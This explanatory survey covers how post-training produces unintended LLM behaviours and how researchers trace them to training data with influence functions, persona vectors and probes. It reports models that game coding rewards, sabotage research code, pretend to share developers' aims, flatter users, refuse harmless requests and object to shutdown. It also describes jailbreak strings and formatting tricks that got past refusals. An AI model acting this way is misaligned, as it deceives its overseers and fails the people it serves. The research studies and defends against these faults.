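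In the last row, training rewards flattery even though the main signal still carries more weight than the ratings.

Withdrawing the update restored the earlier model, which is good evidence that something in the update caused the flattery. It doesn't show that the ratings were responsible, because the update also included fresher data and changes to memory, among other things, and the withdrawal reversed everything at once. OpenAI says that each change had looked beneficial on its own, so the cause may be a combination of changes.

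### A reward for playfulness and a habit of mentioning goblins

A quirk of OpenAI's later models is a clearer example of behavior spreading beyond the prompts that training rewarded. After the launch of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175%, according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026). With GPT-5.4, OpenAI noticed that the word was especially common in responses to users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality setting. That setting accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many per response as elsewhere.

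OpenAI had trained the model with a reward for the playful style of this personality. OpenAI then compared the reward scores of outputs for the same tasks with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets, outputs with these words tended to score higher.

OpenAI applied the reward only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy personality. But as goblin mentions rose under that prompt, they rose by nearly the same proportion without it. The gradient account would predict this if training raised the word's score by a similar amount for every prompt. Adding 1 to a rare word's score makes the word about 2.7 times as probable, whether its probability started at one in 1,000 or one in 100,000.

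Reusing the model's own answers as training data could then strengthen the habit. OpenAI found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins, as well as raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, in the supervised data for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy setting, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did.

The evidence is detailed but correlational. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data, but it reports no results for a model trained after those changes. Mentions in GPT-5.4 fell when OpenAI retired the Nerdy setting in March 2026, but that removed the prompt that brought out the habit rather than the training that caused it.

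### Unintended cues in separate datasets

In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) looked systematically for side effects like these. After pretraining, developers train models on data combined from separate datasets, or "chunks", each meant to teach a particular behavior. If the prompts in one chunk happen to share a feature, such as formal wording, a model may learn to show that chunk's behavior whenever it sees the feature.

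When asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, Claude Haiku 4.5 said this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5 + 8 = 13. It could evidently add the numbers but had learned to contradict questions of this kind. Its answers depended on the exact wording in ways that are hard to explain. In 20 attempts at each wording, it never rejected the sum when asked "Is it true that 2+5=7?", but always did when asked "Is 2+5=7 true?" In another case, a parent wrote that they had accidentally locked their son in his room, and Claude Opus 4.5 treated the message as an amusing riddle whose answer was a donkey.

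The researchers found such cases with SURF, an automated search that needs access only to a model's answers:

1. Describe a type of fault, such as contradicting a user who is right.
2. Pick up to five prompt features at random, such as "the query is in Russian", and have a language model write a prompt that fits them all.
3. Give the prompt to the model being tested, and have a judge model score the answer from 0 to 100 for the fault.
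4. Keep the highest-scoring prompts, make their features more likely to be picked, and repeat.

A round typically has 360 prompts, and the researchers ran about 15 searches in parallel, each for up to 20 rounds. For each model and fault, the table shows the percentage of the 75 final prompts that produced the fault.

| Model | Refusing harmless requests | Wrongly contradicting the user | Ignoring distress or other needs | Unneeded code | Unneeded mathematics |
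|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100 | 52 | 12 | 28 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 39 | 91 | 15 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 | 9 | 39 | 32 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 100 | 23 | 63 | 0 | 4 |
| Gemini 3 | 13 | 12 | 88 | 12 | 8 |
| Grok 4.1 mini | 100 | 13 | 60 | 4 | 24 |
| Tülu 3 | 97 | 85 | 100 | 47 | 13 |

These rates come from prompts that the search selected because they triggered the faults, so they don't show how often ordinary users encounter them. The comparison may also be unfair to Tülu 3, because the prompt features came from its own training data. But when the researchers reworded the worst prompts, the failure rate usually stayed in the tens of percent, so the faults didn't depend on one exact wording. Adding Anthropic's published system prompts made the faults in Claude much rarer but didn't eliminate them.

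### Tracing and testing the cause in Tülu 3

Tülu 3 is a version of Llama 3.1 fine-tuned by the research institute Ai2. Ai2 released all of its training data, so Murray and colleagues could trace faults back to the data with a second tool, TURF. A language model first lists ten features of every training prompt and ten of every response. For a faulty answer, TURF picks out the features most responsible for the fault, finds the 1,000 most similar response features in the training data, and counts how often each prompt feature appears in the matching examples. The likely trigger is the feature with the highest count among those in the prompt that led to the faulty answer.

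One fault was that Tülu 3 wrote code when ordinary requests used formal language. TURF found elaborate vocabulary in the prompts for 831 of the 1,000 matches. The word "elucidate", for example, appears about 2,000 times in the training data, 85% of them in a single coding dataset. A count like this suggests a cause but doesn't prove it, partly because it doesn't adjust for how common a feature is in the data as a whole.

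Some of the suspected causes are a very small part of the training data. Only 220 of about 940,000 examples teach Tülu 3 that Ai2 made it, but the model sometimes attributes other companies' models to Ai2 too. It also refuses harmless questions about the iPhone 13, and its training data includes several refusals to give technical details about that phone. Of these cases, the iPhone case comes closest to a side effect of a single example, but the researchers found the training refusals with a keyword search and did not report retraining the model without them.

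They did retrain models to test two other faults. In one, Tülu 3 denied true statements about inventors, such as that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. The suspected cause was about 250 training examples that correct false claims of the same form, such as that James Watt invented the airplane. The model rejected fewer true statements when trained on fewer of these examples, or when examples that accept true statements were added. Every version still rejected more than 90% of false claims, as intended.

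The 250 examples belong to a dataset of about 11,000 prompts that teach the model to push back against users. Leaving out the rest of that dataset also lowered the rate of wrong rejections, so a developer who examined only the 250 most similar examples would miss part of the cause.

The other test concerned a harmless habit of Tülu 3, which often ends its solutions to two-part mathematics problems with "I hope it is correct". The phrase appears in more than 100,000 training examples. When the researchers removed it from the data, the retrained model never used it. When they instead kept the original data and added examples without the phrase, the model used it less often.

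Both tests covered only supervised training. In the released Tülu 3 models, later preference training and reinforcement learning strengthened some habits and weakened others, but generally did not remove them. The habits also appeared in the versions with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters. These results make it plausible that similar quirks in Claude or GPT-5.1 come from their training data, but nobody outside Anthropic and OpenAI can check.

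### When cheating on coding tasks spreads

Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. In a November 2025 Anthropic study, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues trained a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks and then misbehaved in other ways, a form of emergent misalignment. Murray and colleagues cite the study as evidence that misconduct learned through reward hacking can spread "in the wild".

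The study was partly realistic, because its coding tasks came from the environments that Anthropic uses to train Claude and the model learned to cheat through reinforcement learning. For example, it ended programs early so that they appeared to pass their tests. Nobody trained the model to misbehave outside these tasks.

For the experiment, the researchers chose tasks they knew a model could cheat on and told the model about the tricks beforehand, either through invented documents or in the prompt. The study therefore shows what can happen once a model learns to cheat, but not how likely a model is to learn this in an ordinary training run. The researchers did not release the model.

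The trained model cooperated with malicious users and pretended to share its developers' aims. When asked to work on the code for the study itself, it tried to sabotage the research in about 12% of attempts. After safety training on ordinary conversations, it behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved as an agent, taking actions over many steps. Preventing the model from learning to cheat also prevented the wider misconduct, which is direct evidence that the cheating caused it. Changing the training prompt to present cheating as acceptable also prevented the wider misconduct, even though the model still cheated.

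### Why developers found most of these problems late

Developers can easily miss a side effect that they don't test for. When OpenAI updated GPT-4o, its release process had no test for flattery. The other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results. The users' approval was also weak evidence that the model behaved well, because OpenAI had trained the updated model partly on user approval.

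A rare habit is hard to notice even with the right test. If a strange word appears in one answer in 10,000, a sample of 1,000 answers has only about a 10% chance of containing it. The habit becomes visible once millions of people use the model. OpenAI first investigated GPT-5.1's mentions of goblins after users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had seen a few of these mentions asked for them to be included in the check.

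Developers also examine what models do during training. Anthropic had an automated system review several hundred thousand transcripts from the reinforcement learning of Opus 4.8. In about 0.1% of training episodes, the model speculated about how to satisfy a grader in ways that departed from the task. For Opus 5, Anthropic reviewed more than a million transcripts. Such reviews can reveal cheating on the training tasks, but they may miss side effects that appear only on other prompts. In the Nerdy training, an answer that mentioned a goblin would have looked like a success.

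Developers could find more of these problems before release with searches such as SURF, but they would first have to describe the fault, and few would have thought to search for goblins. A developer can also start training the next model before finding the cause. OpenAI had already started training GPT-5.5 when it traced the goblins to the Nerdy reward, so it had to suppress them with an instruction in the prompt of Codex, its coding tool.

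## How is a side effect traced to the examples behind it?

Researchers trace a side effect using data attribution, which scores every training example by how much it probably contributed to the behavior. They then retrain the model without the highest-scoring examples and check whether the behavior changes. The main tests of this method remove hundreds or thousands of examples at a time, so they do not confirm the score of any one example.

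### The influence function

Many of these scores derive from the influence function, which comes from the statistics of the 1970s. It estimates, without retraining, how a behavior would change if one example had slightly more weight in training. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, give the formula as

influence of example *z* on behavior *f* = −∇f · H⁻¹ ∇L(*z*)

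It has three factors:

- ∇L(*z*) is the gradient of the loss on the example. Training moves the weights in the opposite direction, which explains the minus sign.
- H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how sharply the loss on the whole dataset curves in each direction. Its inverse, H⁻¹, converts the example's pull on the weights into the distance they would end up moving.
- ∇f is the gradient of the behavior, which lists how much the behavior changes with each weight. The behavior can be any quantity that varies smoothly with the weights, such as the log-probability of a harmful answer.

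In a dataset of *N* examples, adding a second copy of *z* changes *f* by about 1/*N* times the influence of *z* on *f*, and removing *z* changes *f* by about the same amount in the opposite direction.

### What the inverse Hessian adds

Without H⁻¹, the formula is the gradient dot product that describes a single training step. The dot product leaves out the effect of training on the rest of the data. If an example moves the weights in a direction that raises the loss on many other examples, later steps on those examples move the weights back. The loss curves sharply in such a direction, so the inverse Hessian shrinks the estimated effect.

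Suppose a behavior depends equally on two weights, so that ∇f = (1, 1), and each of two examples affects only one of them.

| Gradient of the example's loss | Curvature in that direction | Plain dot product | With inverse Hessian | With damping of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 0) | 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| (0, −1) | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 5 |

The examples have equal influence under the plain dot product. With the inverse Hessian, the example in the bottom row has 100 times as much influence, because little of the other data counteracts it. According to *Steering by Influence* (2026), this correction favors examples that affect the behavior in question over directions that disturb the model broadly. The correction could matter for side effects, because data unrelated to a behavior does little to reverse a change in it.

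The formula assumes that training has reached a single lowest point of the loss, but fine-tuning usually stops earlier. Some directions may then have zero or negative curvature, which makes the inverse unstable or meaningless. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, attributes the original formula's poor results in practice to such unrealistic assumptions. The usual fix is to replace H with a similar matrix that never has negative curvature and add a constant, called damping, to the curvature in every direction. In the table, damping halves the larger influence and barely changes the smaller one.

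Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, compared the predicted effects of removing a training example with the results of retraining without it. The two agreed well for logistic regression but poorly for neural networks. Most of the gap arose because retraining starts from fresh weights, damping holds the weights near their current values, and the original model had not finished training. Errors in the calculation itself were at least ten times smaller for most networks.

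Bae and colleagues conclude that the formula accurately estimates how the finished model would change if someone nudged it away from an example while keeping its weights and other predictions nearly the same. This differs from the leave-one-out effect, though it may be enough to find influential or mislabeled examples. The two may be somewhat closer in fine-tuning, because every run starts from the same pretrained model. Grosse and colleagues still expect the formula to miss large reorganizations of a network during training.

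### Approximations for large models

The Hessian of a model with 7 billion weights has about 49 quintillion entries, far too many to store. EK-FAC, the approximation that Grosse and colleagues use, reduces the problem in three steps:

1. Treat each layer separately.
2. Within a layer, treat the incoming activations and the error signals at its output as independent. Two small matrices can then replace one huge one.
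3. Use the small matrices to find the main directions of curvature, then measure the curvature along each direction from the model's gradients.

For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the full matrix would have about 280 trillion entries, while the two small ones together have about 34 million. With this method, Grosse and colleagues computed influences for models with up to 52 billion weights, about as accurately as a much slower standard method. They covered only part of each layer's weights, which can reduce accuracy. In a very small language model, the same restriction lowered EK-FAC's accuracy score from 0.612 to 0.523, according to *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025).

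A simpler approximation drops the Hessian and uses the cosine similarity between the two gradients. Dividing their dot product by their lengths keeps examples with unusually large gradients from dominating every ranking.

Researchers also shorten the gradients by random projection, which multiplies each one by a fixed matrix of random numbers. This preserves dot products on average, though not exactly for each pair. For example, two gradients with a similarity of zero typically have a similarity of about 0.03, positive or negative, after they are shortened to 1,024 numbers.

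### Making a behavior the query

The formula differentiates a chosen behavior, called the query. Grosse and colleagues used single passages as queries, such as a reply in which an AI assistant objects to being shut down. For a model with 810 million weights, the most influential training passages only shared words with the reply, such as "continue" and "existing". For the 52-billion-weight model, the most influential passage was a science-fiction scene in which a lonely computer pleads with a crew to stay.

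A side effect is a tendency across many answers, so a single passage represents it poorly. Paulo and colleagues built a query for misalignment from all 44 of their test questions:

1. Sample ten answers to each question from the fine-tuned model.
2. Have a judge model score each answer from 0 (misaligned) to 9 (aligned).
3. Subtract each answer's score from the average for its question.
4. Multiply the gradient of each answer's log-probability by this difference, and add up the results.

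If three answers to a question score 1, 4 and 7, their multipliers are +3, 0 and −3. Features that all the answers share, such as being in English or giving advice, therefore tend to cancel, leaving mostly the difference between misaligned and aligned answers.

The researchers tested their models on the same questions they had used for scoring, so the scores could have been specific to those questions. To check, they repeated the scoring with half of the questions, tested the models on all of them, and got similar results.

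### Removing examples and retraining

An influence score predicts how a behavior would change if an example were removed from the training data. The proper test is to remove the high-scoring examples, retrain, and compare the result with retraining after removing the same number of random examples. Checking whether high-scoring examples look harmful doesn't test the prediction, because an example can look harmful without causing the behavior.

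Paulo and colleagues ran this test on Olmo 3 with their 5,900 examples of bad career advice. They did 12 training runs on each version of the dataset, combining four sets of starting LoRA weights with three orders of the data. They also ranked the examples with WildGuard, an open safety classifier that rates how harmful a text is.

| Fifth of the dataset removed | Misaligned answers after retraining (%) |
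|---|---|
| None | about 45 |
| Random | about 45 |
| Most influential | about 40 |
| Least influential | almost 55 |
| Most harmful according to WildGuard | no significant change |
| Least harmful according to WildGuard | about 47 |

The two removals were the same size, but the resulting rates were almost 15 points apart. The sampling error for such a difference is about one point, not counting variation between runs. Repeating some of the remaining data to keep the number of training steps constant made almost no difference. Ranking the examples by length or training loss predicted little.

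Removing the least influential examples of bad advice made the model worse, apparently because they dilute the others. Many of them are only mildly bad, such as recommending beginner Excel classes to a business analyst with nine years' experience. One of the most influential examples is advice to an architect to prepare for data analysis by drawing more detailed blueprints.

The differences were larger when the researchers trained on only a small part of the data. One selection of 5% of the examples (295) led to a misalignment rate of up to 60%, while a selection of low-influence examples led to only 20%. The low-influence examples were still harmful, since the original model's rate was below 5%. A single pass through 1% of the data (59 examples) had little effect. When the researchers repeated the 59 examples to match the length of a full run, the most influential 59 restored most of the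 misalignment, while the least influential 59 caused barely any.

The researchers also sorted the data into ten groups by influence score and trained a model on each group separately. Misalignment generally rose with predicted influence across the groups, from about 20 points below the rate for a random tenth of the data to about 20 points above it. This may be partly because some examples are better at teaching the narrow task of giving bad career advice. Training on the least influential fifth also reduced bad career advice, from about 95% of answers to just under 80%.

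Paulo and colleagues have no convincing explanation for what makes an example influential. Overconfident and clearly wrong advice tended to have higher influence scores, but the correlation was moderate, and selecting examples by these qualities worked less well than selecting them by influence. In the GPT-4o experiments, by contrast, datasets of subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than datasets of obviously wrong advice.

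### Do the same examples matter to every model?

Random variation in training affects the scores as well as the behavior. When Paulo and colleagues scored the same examples using two runs of the same model with different random seeds, the rankings correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. An example near the top in one run may therefore be some way down in another. This is also a reason to test examples in groups.

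Different models agreed less. On bad automotive advice, most correlations between models ranged from 0.3 to 0.6, and on career and educational advice some were negative. Every Qwen, Llama and Olmo model in the study became misaligned, and in each one, removing the most influential fifth of the examples led to less misalignment than removing the least influential fifth.

Rankings from one model partly worked on another. Filtering Olmo's data with scores from a Qwen or Llama model usually produced a smaller gap between the two removals than filtering with Olmo's own scores. Rankings from models in the same family were not clearly more alike than rankings from models in different families. Influence therefore depends on both the example and the model, so a list of dangerous examples from one model is only a rough guide for another.

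### Why a better classifier need not be a better filter

Paulo and colleagues also mixed bad advice with an equal amount of good advice. They used the AUC, the probability that a random bad example scores higher than a random good one, to measure how well each score separated the two. WildGuard had an AUC of 0.9998 and EK-FAC had 0.9171. Yet removing the fifth of the examples that EK-FAC ranked highest reduced misalignment slightly more than removing WildGuard's top fifth.

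This is probably because the AUC ignores differences in strength among the bad examples. Half of the data was bad, so a filter that removed only a fifth of the data didn't have to find every bad example. At the extremes of their rankings, WildGuard was right about every example and EK-FAC was right about 96% of them. Suppose half of the bad examples contribute 3 units of misalignment each and the other half contribute 1. Removing 1,000 bad examples without regard to strength would then remove 2,000 units, while removing 960 strong ones and 40 harmless examples would remove 2,880.

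The advantage should disappear when the filter removes as many examples as there are bad ones, because each good example removed by mistake then leaves a bad one in the data. Rosser and Lee tested this case in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations and removed 6,000 examples with each method.

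| Method of choosing what to remove | Risky examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 0 | 18.7 |
| Random | 3,019 | 13.9 |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.2 |
| Shift in activations during fine-tuning | 4,058 | 6.1 |
| Classifier trained on activations | 4,583 | 2.7 |
| Language model as judge | 5,837 | 0.0 |

The judge's accuracy was decisive in this test. However, the method based on activation shifts removed fewer risky examples than EK-FAC and still resulted in half the misalignment rate. EK-FAC was evidently worse at identifying the risky examples that mattered, so its success with career advice may not extend to other data.

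### Querying a concept instead of an answer

A common objection to influence scores is that they favor examples that share words with the query. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which a simple keyword search matched or beat influence-based methods at finding the source of a fact. This preference may partly reflect real effects, since Matelsky and colleagues found that the measured effects of training on a statement also depended strongly on shared words. But the preference is a problem if a developer wants to trace a trait such as malice and the query mentions other subjects.

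Kowal and colleagues grouped the training data by features from a sparse autoencoder. In one of their queries, a misaligned model gives advice on violent revenge and mentions identity checks, privacy and free-speech law. With the standard influence function, the most influential groups for this query were about topics such as legal terms, tax relief and food.

Concept Influence changes only the query. It takes a direction in activation space, such as a persona vector *v*, and replaces the probability of an answer with the strength of that direction:

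*f* = *v* · (activations at one layer)

The rest of the formula stays the same. For the revenge query, the top groups now concerned slavery, conspiracy theories and crime.

Kowal and colleagues tested the method by retraining models on four datasets, which covered extreme opinions, medical advice, insecure code and flawed mathematics. Half of each dataset was harmless and half was bad. A judge then rated how "evil" the retrained models were. Concept Influence did better than the standard influence function on all four datasets. With the insecure-code data, models trained on the full dataset had an evil score of about 1%, while those trained on the most influential subset scored about ten times as high. Faster methods that compare activations without gradients, such as projection difference, often did about as well, but they were unreliable on flawed mathematics, which is very unlike the test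 questions.

The results were different for OASST1, a real collection of conversations written by people, of which 2% to 3% are toxic. Fine-tuning a Qwen2 model on all the English conversations raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. The simplest activation score gave the best result. Training on the 5% of conversations ranked safest by this score gave the same instruction-following score and an evil score of 0.8. Some of the difference in evil scores could come from training for fewer steps.

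The comparison also built the standard method's query from only one to five answers. A query like that of Paulo and colleagues, built from 440 contrasted answers, should be less affected by shared wording, so the advantage over it may be smaller.

### Which words carry the effect

Attribution can also go below the level of the example. Masud and Parvez (2026), in *TAME*, scored each token in 6,849 wrong answers to medical questions. They started from a published LoRA adapter that makes a Llama model misaligned and measured how much it raised each token's log-probability:

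score of a token = log p(token | with the adapter) − log p(token | without it)

The highest-scoring 5% of the 409,330 tokens accounted for 32% of the total increase. Medical terms were rare among these tokens, while words of unwarranted certainty, such as "completely", "perfectly" and "safe", were common. This fits the finding that overconfident career advice tends to be influential. But in a Qwen model, the pattern largely disappeared when the researchers compared only tokens that were similarly hard to predict.

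A high score means that fine-tuning made a token more probable, but it doesn't show that the token caused the misalignment. To test for cause, Masud and Parvez trained new, smaller models on the same text but ignored the loss on the 40% of tokens with the highest scores. As a control, they ignored the loss on a random 40% instead.

| Training | Misaligned answers, Llama 3.2 1B (%) | Misaligned answers, Qwen2.5 1.5B (%) |
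|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 8.6 | 4.5 |
| Without a random 40% | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| Without the top 40% | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The effect is striking, but removing the same number of tokens at random was not a closely matched control. High-scoring tokens tend to be ones the original model found improbable, so removing them takes away much more of the training signal. The models trained without the top-scoring tokens also learned the bad advice less well. The Llama model's perplexity on unseen wrong answers was 12.5, compared with 6.3 after ordinary training, and most of this difference was on words of certainty and other nonmedical words. The experiment also used only one run per condition, so it is preliminary evidence that confident wording matters more than medical content.

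### Insecure code and the answers it leads to

Insecure code is a harder test for attribution, because it shares almost no words with the harmful answers that models give after training on it. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) collected clearly misaligned answers from each of two models that others had fine-tuned on insecure code. They then compared the gradients of these answers with those of the 6,000 insecure examples and their 6,000 secure counterparts.

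Insecure code had the more similar gradient in most comparisons. The AUC, which is 0.5 at chance, was 0.865 for a 24-billion-weight Mistral model but only 0.604 for a Qwen model. This is direct evidence that code and unrelated harmful answers can pull the weights in similar directions. The researchers did not retrain these models without particular pieces of code, so the result does not show which pieces caused the misalignment. They also simplified the method by dropping the Hessian and covering only the last four blocks of layers.

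Reddy and colleagues did retrain in a second experiment. They removed the 20% of Tülu 3's 939,343 supervised examples whose gradients were most similar to those of a large set of unsafe answers, then trained three small models on the rest. They attacked these models with character strings optimized to make them comply with harmful requests. For comparison, they separately removed the 20% that a language model judged least safe.

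| Model | Successful attacks, all data (%) | Judge's choice removed (%) | Gradient choice removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7 | 47.3 | 37 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38 | 39 | 30 |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48 | 46 | 41 |

The gradients captured something the judge had missed. The removed examples included many solutions whose Python code fails with an error and many simple arithmetic stories, though the researchers call these patterns only suggestive. All the scores came from a Qwen model with 0.6 billion weights, but they also worked for the other model families. This may be because a coarse ranking is good enough when the filter removes almost 190,000 examples.

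### A fault in real preference data

In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri traced a fault that no one had introduced on purpose. After supervised training, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model refused harmful requests. After preference training with DPO, it still refused them when they were stated plainly, but often complied when they included a formatting instruction. For example, it refused every time when asked to write a message spreading false information about a competitor, but complied in 95% of attempts when the request added "no more than 50 words".

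The method uses activations from the model before DPO and has three steps:

1. Find prompts on which the model refuses before DPO and complies afterward. For each, subtract the average activation for the refusal from that for the harmful response. The average over 150 such prompts is the behavior's direction.
2. For each preference pair in the training data, subtract the average activation for the rejected response from that for the preferred one.
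3. Rank the pairs by the cosine similarity between their direction and the behavior's.

In the top five pairs, the preferred response complied with a crude or mocking request and the rejected response refused. One request was for a poem ridiculing a public figure's looks. In the bottom five pairs, the labels were reversed, so the dataset rewarded both compliance and refusal.

The researchers then changed the dataset of about 378,000 pairs and repeated the DPO training. Removing the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs reduced harmful responses to 120 real user prompts by 63%. Swapping the labels of those pairs instead reduced harmful responses by 78% but slightly lowered performance in mathematics. A gradient-based method and a language model judge both achieved smaller reductions with 30,000 pairs, but they did better when the researchers removed the fewest pairs.

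The source of the responses also mattered. Twenty language models had written them, and GPT-4o had chosen the preferred ones. Leaving out every pair with a response from any of four suspect models reduced the fault by 84%. But this filter is much less selective, since it would remove about 37% of all pairs if each model had written an equal share of the responses.

Goodfire's result is strong evidence that one part of an ordinary preference dataset caused a specific side effect. But that part contained 30,000 pairs, or 8% of the data. Nobody retrained the model with only the mocking poem removed, and the poem's effect alone was probably too small to measure.

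### Why effects don't add up

The influence function gives the effect of a group of examples as the sum of their individual effects, which is accurate only for small changes. Suppose a model has one weight, and training sets it to the average of ten numbers: eight zeros and two tens. The weight is then 2. The formula predicts that removing one ten lowers the weight by 0.8 and removing both lowers it by 1.6. The actual drops are 0.89 and 2.

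In this example, the formula underestimates the effect of every group, but it still ranks groups of equal size correctly. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, similarly found that predicted group effects in real datasets correlated well with actual effects, even when the errors were large. They also showed that this correlation is not guaranteed.

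In fine-tuning, influence scores can instead overestimate the effect of removing examples, because the remaining examples can make up for the missing ones. The scores are therefore more useful for deciding which examples to examine than for estimating how much removing them will reduce the rate of a behavior. They also don't show how examples interact, as Paulo and colleagues acknowledge.

In the extreme case, almost any part of the data can produce the behavior. Rosser and Lee fine-tuned an early version of Olmo 3 on about 25,000 ordinary examples and tried to trace seven habits, including using bold text, presenting both sides of an issue and telling users that their feelings are valid. They removed the 10% or 25% of examples ranked highest by several attribution methods. For every habit except refusal, this generally worked no better than removing examples at random. Only about 0.2% of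 the examples combined the word "valid" with a word such as "feelings", yet removing the top 10% did not make the model call feelings valid less often.

Training on coding problems alone also brought out most of the habits, though not refusal. Rosser and Lee suggest that the model had already learned these habits as part of an assistant persona, and that almost any fine-tuning on conversations makes it adopt that persona. Filtering worked somewhat better when training started from an earlier version of the model, which had seen less assistant-like data. If Rosser and Lee are right, such habits come mostly from earlier training, and ranking the fine-tuning examples could not reveal their cause.

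## Can side effects be predicted before training?

Unlike attribution, which starts from a behavior someone has already noticed in a trained model, a forecast has to be made from the data and the model before fine-tuning. Forecasts are now clearly better than chance when a developer can name the behavior in advance, but they are much less reliable when nobody knows which behavior to look for. Some side effects also depend on the model's earlier training, which the fine-tuning data doesn't reveal.

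A developer might want to know any of three things:

- how strongly a known behavior, such as flattery, will change
- which behavior will change, out of everything the model does
- which training examples carry the most risk

A method that works for one of these can fail at another. Sun and colleagues, for example, could use the probability of an invented text's keyword to predict how far the text's effects would spread, but they already knew which keyword to measure.

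### Scoring examples with a persona vector

Projection difference comes from the 2025 work that introduced persona vectors. It ranks examples by risk, and its average over a dataset serves as a forecast of how strongly a trait will change. The model first writes its own response to each training prompt. The score is then

projection difference = *v* · (activation on the training response − activation on the model's own response)

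where *v* is the persona vector for a trait such as malice. A high score means that the training response shows more of the trait than the response the model would have given anyway.

Suppose activations have only two entries and the persona vector for malice is (0.8, 0.6). The table compares three invented training examples. The last column shows the score for the training response without the model's own response.

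| Training example | Activation on training response | Activation on model's own response | Projection difference | Training response alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reckless advice about savings | (3, 1) | (1, 1) | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| Scene from a crime novel | (4, 3) | (4, 2) | 0.6 | 5.0 |
| Recipe in verse | (1, 3) | (1.6, 2.2) | 0 | 2.6 |

The crime scene has the highest score in the last column, but the model's own response to that prompt would have been nearly as dark, so training on it changes little. The advice about savings moves the model furthest toward malice. The recipe in verse also differs from what the model would have written, but the difference is perpendicular to the persona vector. The average projection difference for this small dataset is about 0.7.

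*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that projection difference can flag examples that ordinary content filters based on language models miss. It is also fairly fast. Kowal and colleagues scored 1,000 examples in 142 seconds, compared with 1,161 seconds for influence functions, which also need a slow calculation of the Hessian beforehand. At those speeds, scoring the roughly 2.15 million supervised examples for Olmo 3 Instruct would take three and a half days with projection difference and 29 days with influence functions. Scoring the training response alone took 57 seconds per 1,000 examples, because the model didn't have to generate any text.

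Projection difference gave results comparable to the slower methods on OASST1, the collection of human conversations on which the simplest score had worked best. Like the tests of influence scores, this test involved retraining models on groups of examples, so it doesn't confirm the score of any individual example.

### Why the score approximates an influence score

Kowal and colleagues show that projection difference is a simplified influence function. The derivation starts from their Concept Influence score, in which the behavior of interest is the strength of the persona vector on a test prompt, and simplifies it in four steps:

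1. Drop the inverse Hessian. This leaves the dot product of two gradients, one for the persona vector's strength on the test prompt and one for the loss on the training example.
2. Use the chain rule to write each gradient in terms of the activations at one layer. The score becomes *v* · *M* · *g*, where *g* is the gradient of the training loss with respect to those activations. The matrix *M* describes how much a weight change that shifts the activations on the training text also shifts them on the test prompt.
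3. Replace *M* with the identity matrix, which leaves *v* · *g*.
4. Replace *g* with the difference between the two activations in the formula for projection difference, since training pushes the model from its own response toward the training response.

The third step, which drops *M*, is the most damaging simplification. Like the kernel, *M* determines how strongly training on one text affects the answer to another. Using the score without it means assuming that every training example carries over equally well to every prompt. A dataset of bad code and a dataset of bad advice could then have the same average score, even if only the advice affected ordinary conversations.

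This may be why the method was unreliable on flawed mathematics. Scores based on a persona vector also tended to agree more with one another than with standard influence scores, and Kowal and colleagues suggest the two types of score measure different notions of influence. Li and colleagues' distance between activations has the opposite limitation, since it distinguishes between prompts but not between traits.

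### Reading preference data for what it rewards

A persona vector exists only for a trait that someone has thought to describe. In June 2026, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, used a sparse autoencoder to search a preference dataset for likely changes without naming them first. Their main method has four steps:

1. Record which features are active in each response, and group features that tend to be active together.
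2. Sort the preference pairs by what their responses are about, ignoring which response was preferred.
3. For each topic, measure how much more often a group of features is active in the preferred responses than in the rejected ones, and subtract the same figure for the rest of the dataset.
4. Keep only differences that have the same sign in two separate halves of the data.

Suppose refusal features are active in 30% of preferred responses to unsafe requests and 50% of rejected ones, with no such gap elsewhere in the data. The difference is −20 points, so the method predicts that training will make the model refuse unsafe requests less often. The subtraction in step 3 matters because preferred responses are often longer, which makes many features look rewarded.

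The researchers applied this to Dolci, the open data used for Olmo 3, and then used DPO to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on it. The predicted changes in features explained about 90% of the variation in how the model's answers changed after DPO (*R*² = 0.9). A second version, which starts from groups of similar prompts instead of similar responses, had an *R*² of 0.58. Its groups often made up only about 0.1% of the data, so their effects were small and hard to measure.

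Those comparisons used prompts from Dolci itself, so they mainly show that the model learned what the data rewarded. Separate safety benchmarks gave a better test of side effects. The method found pairs in which the preferred response complied with an unsafe request, which suggested that DPO would weaken the model's safeguards. After training, the model complied with harmful requests on these benchmarks more often than before. The same happened with other models of up to 70 billion weights.

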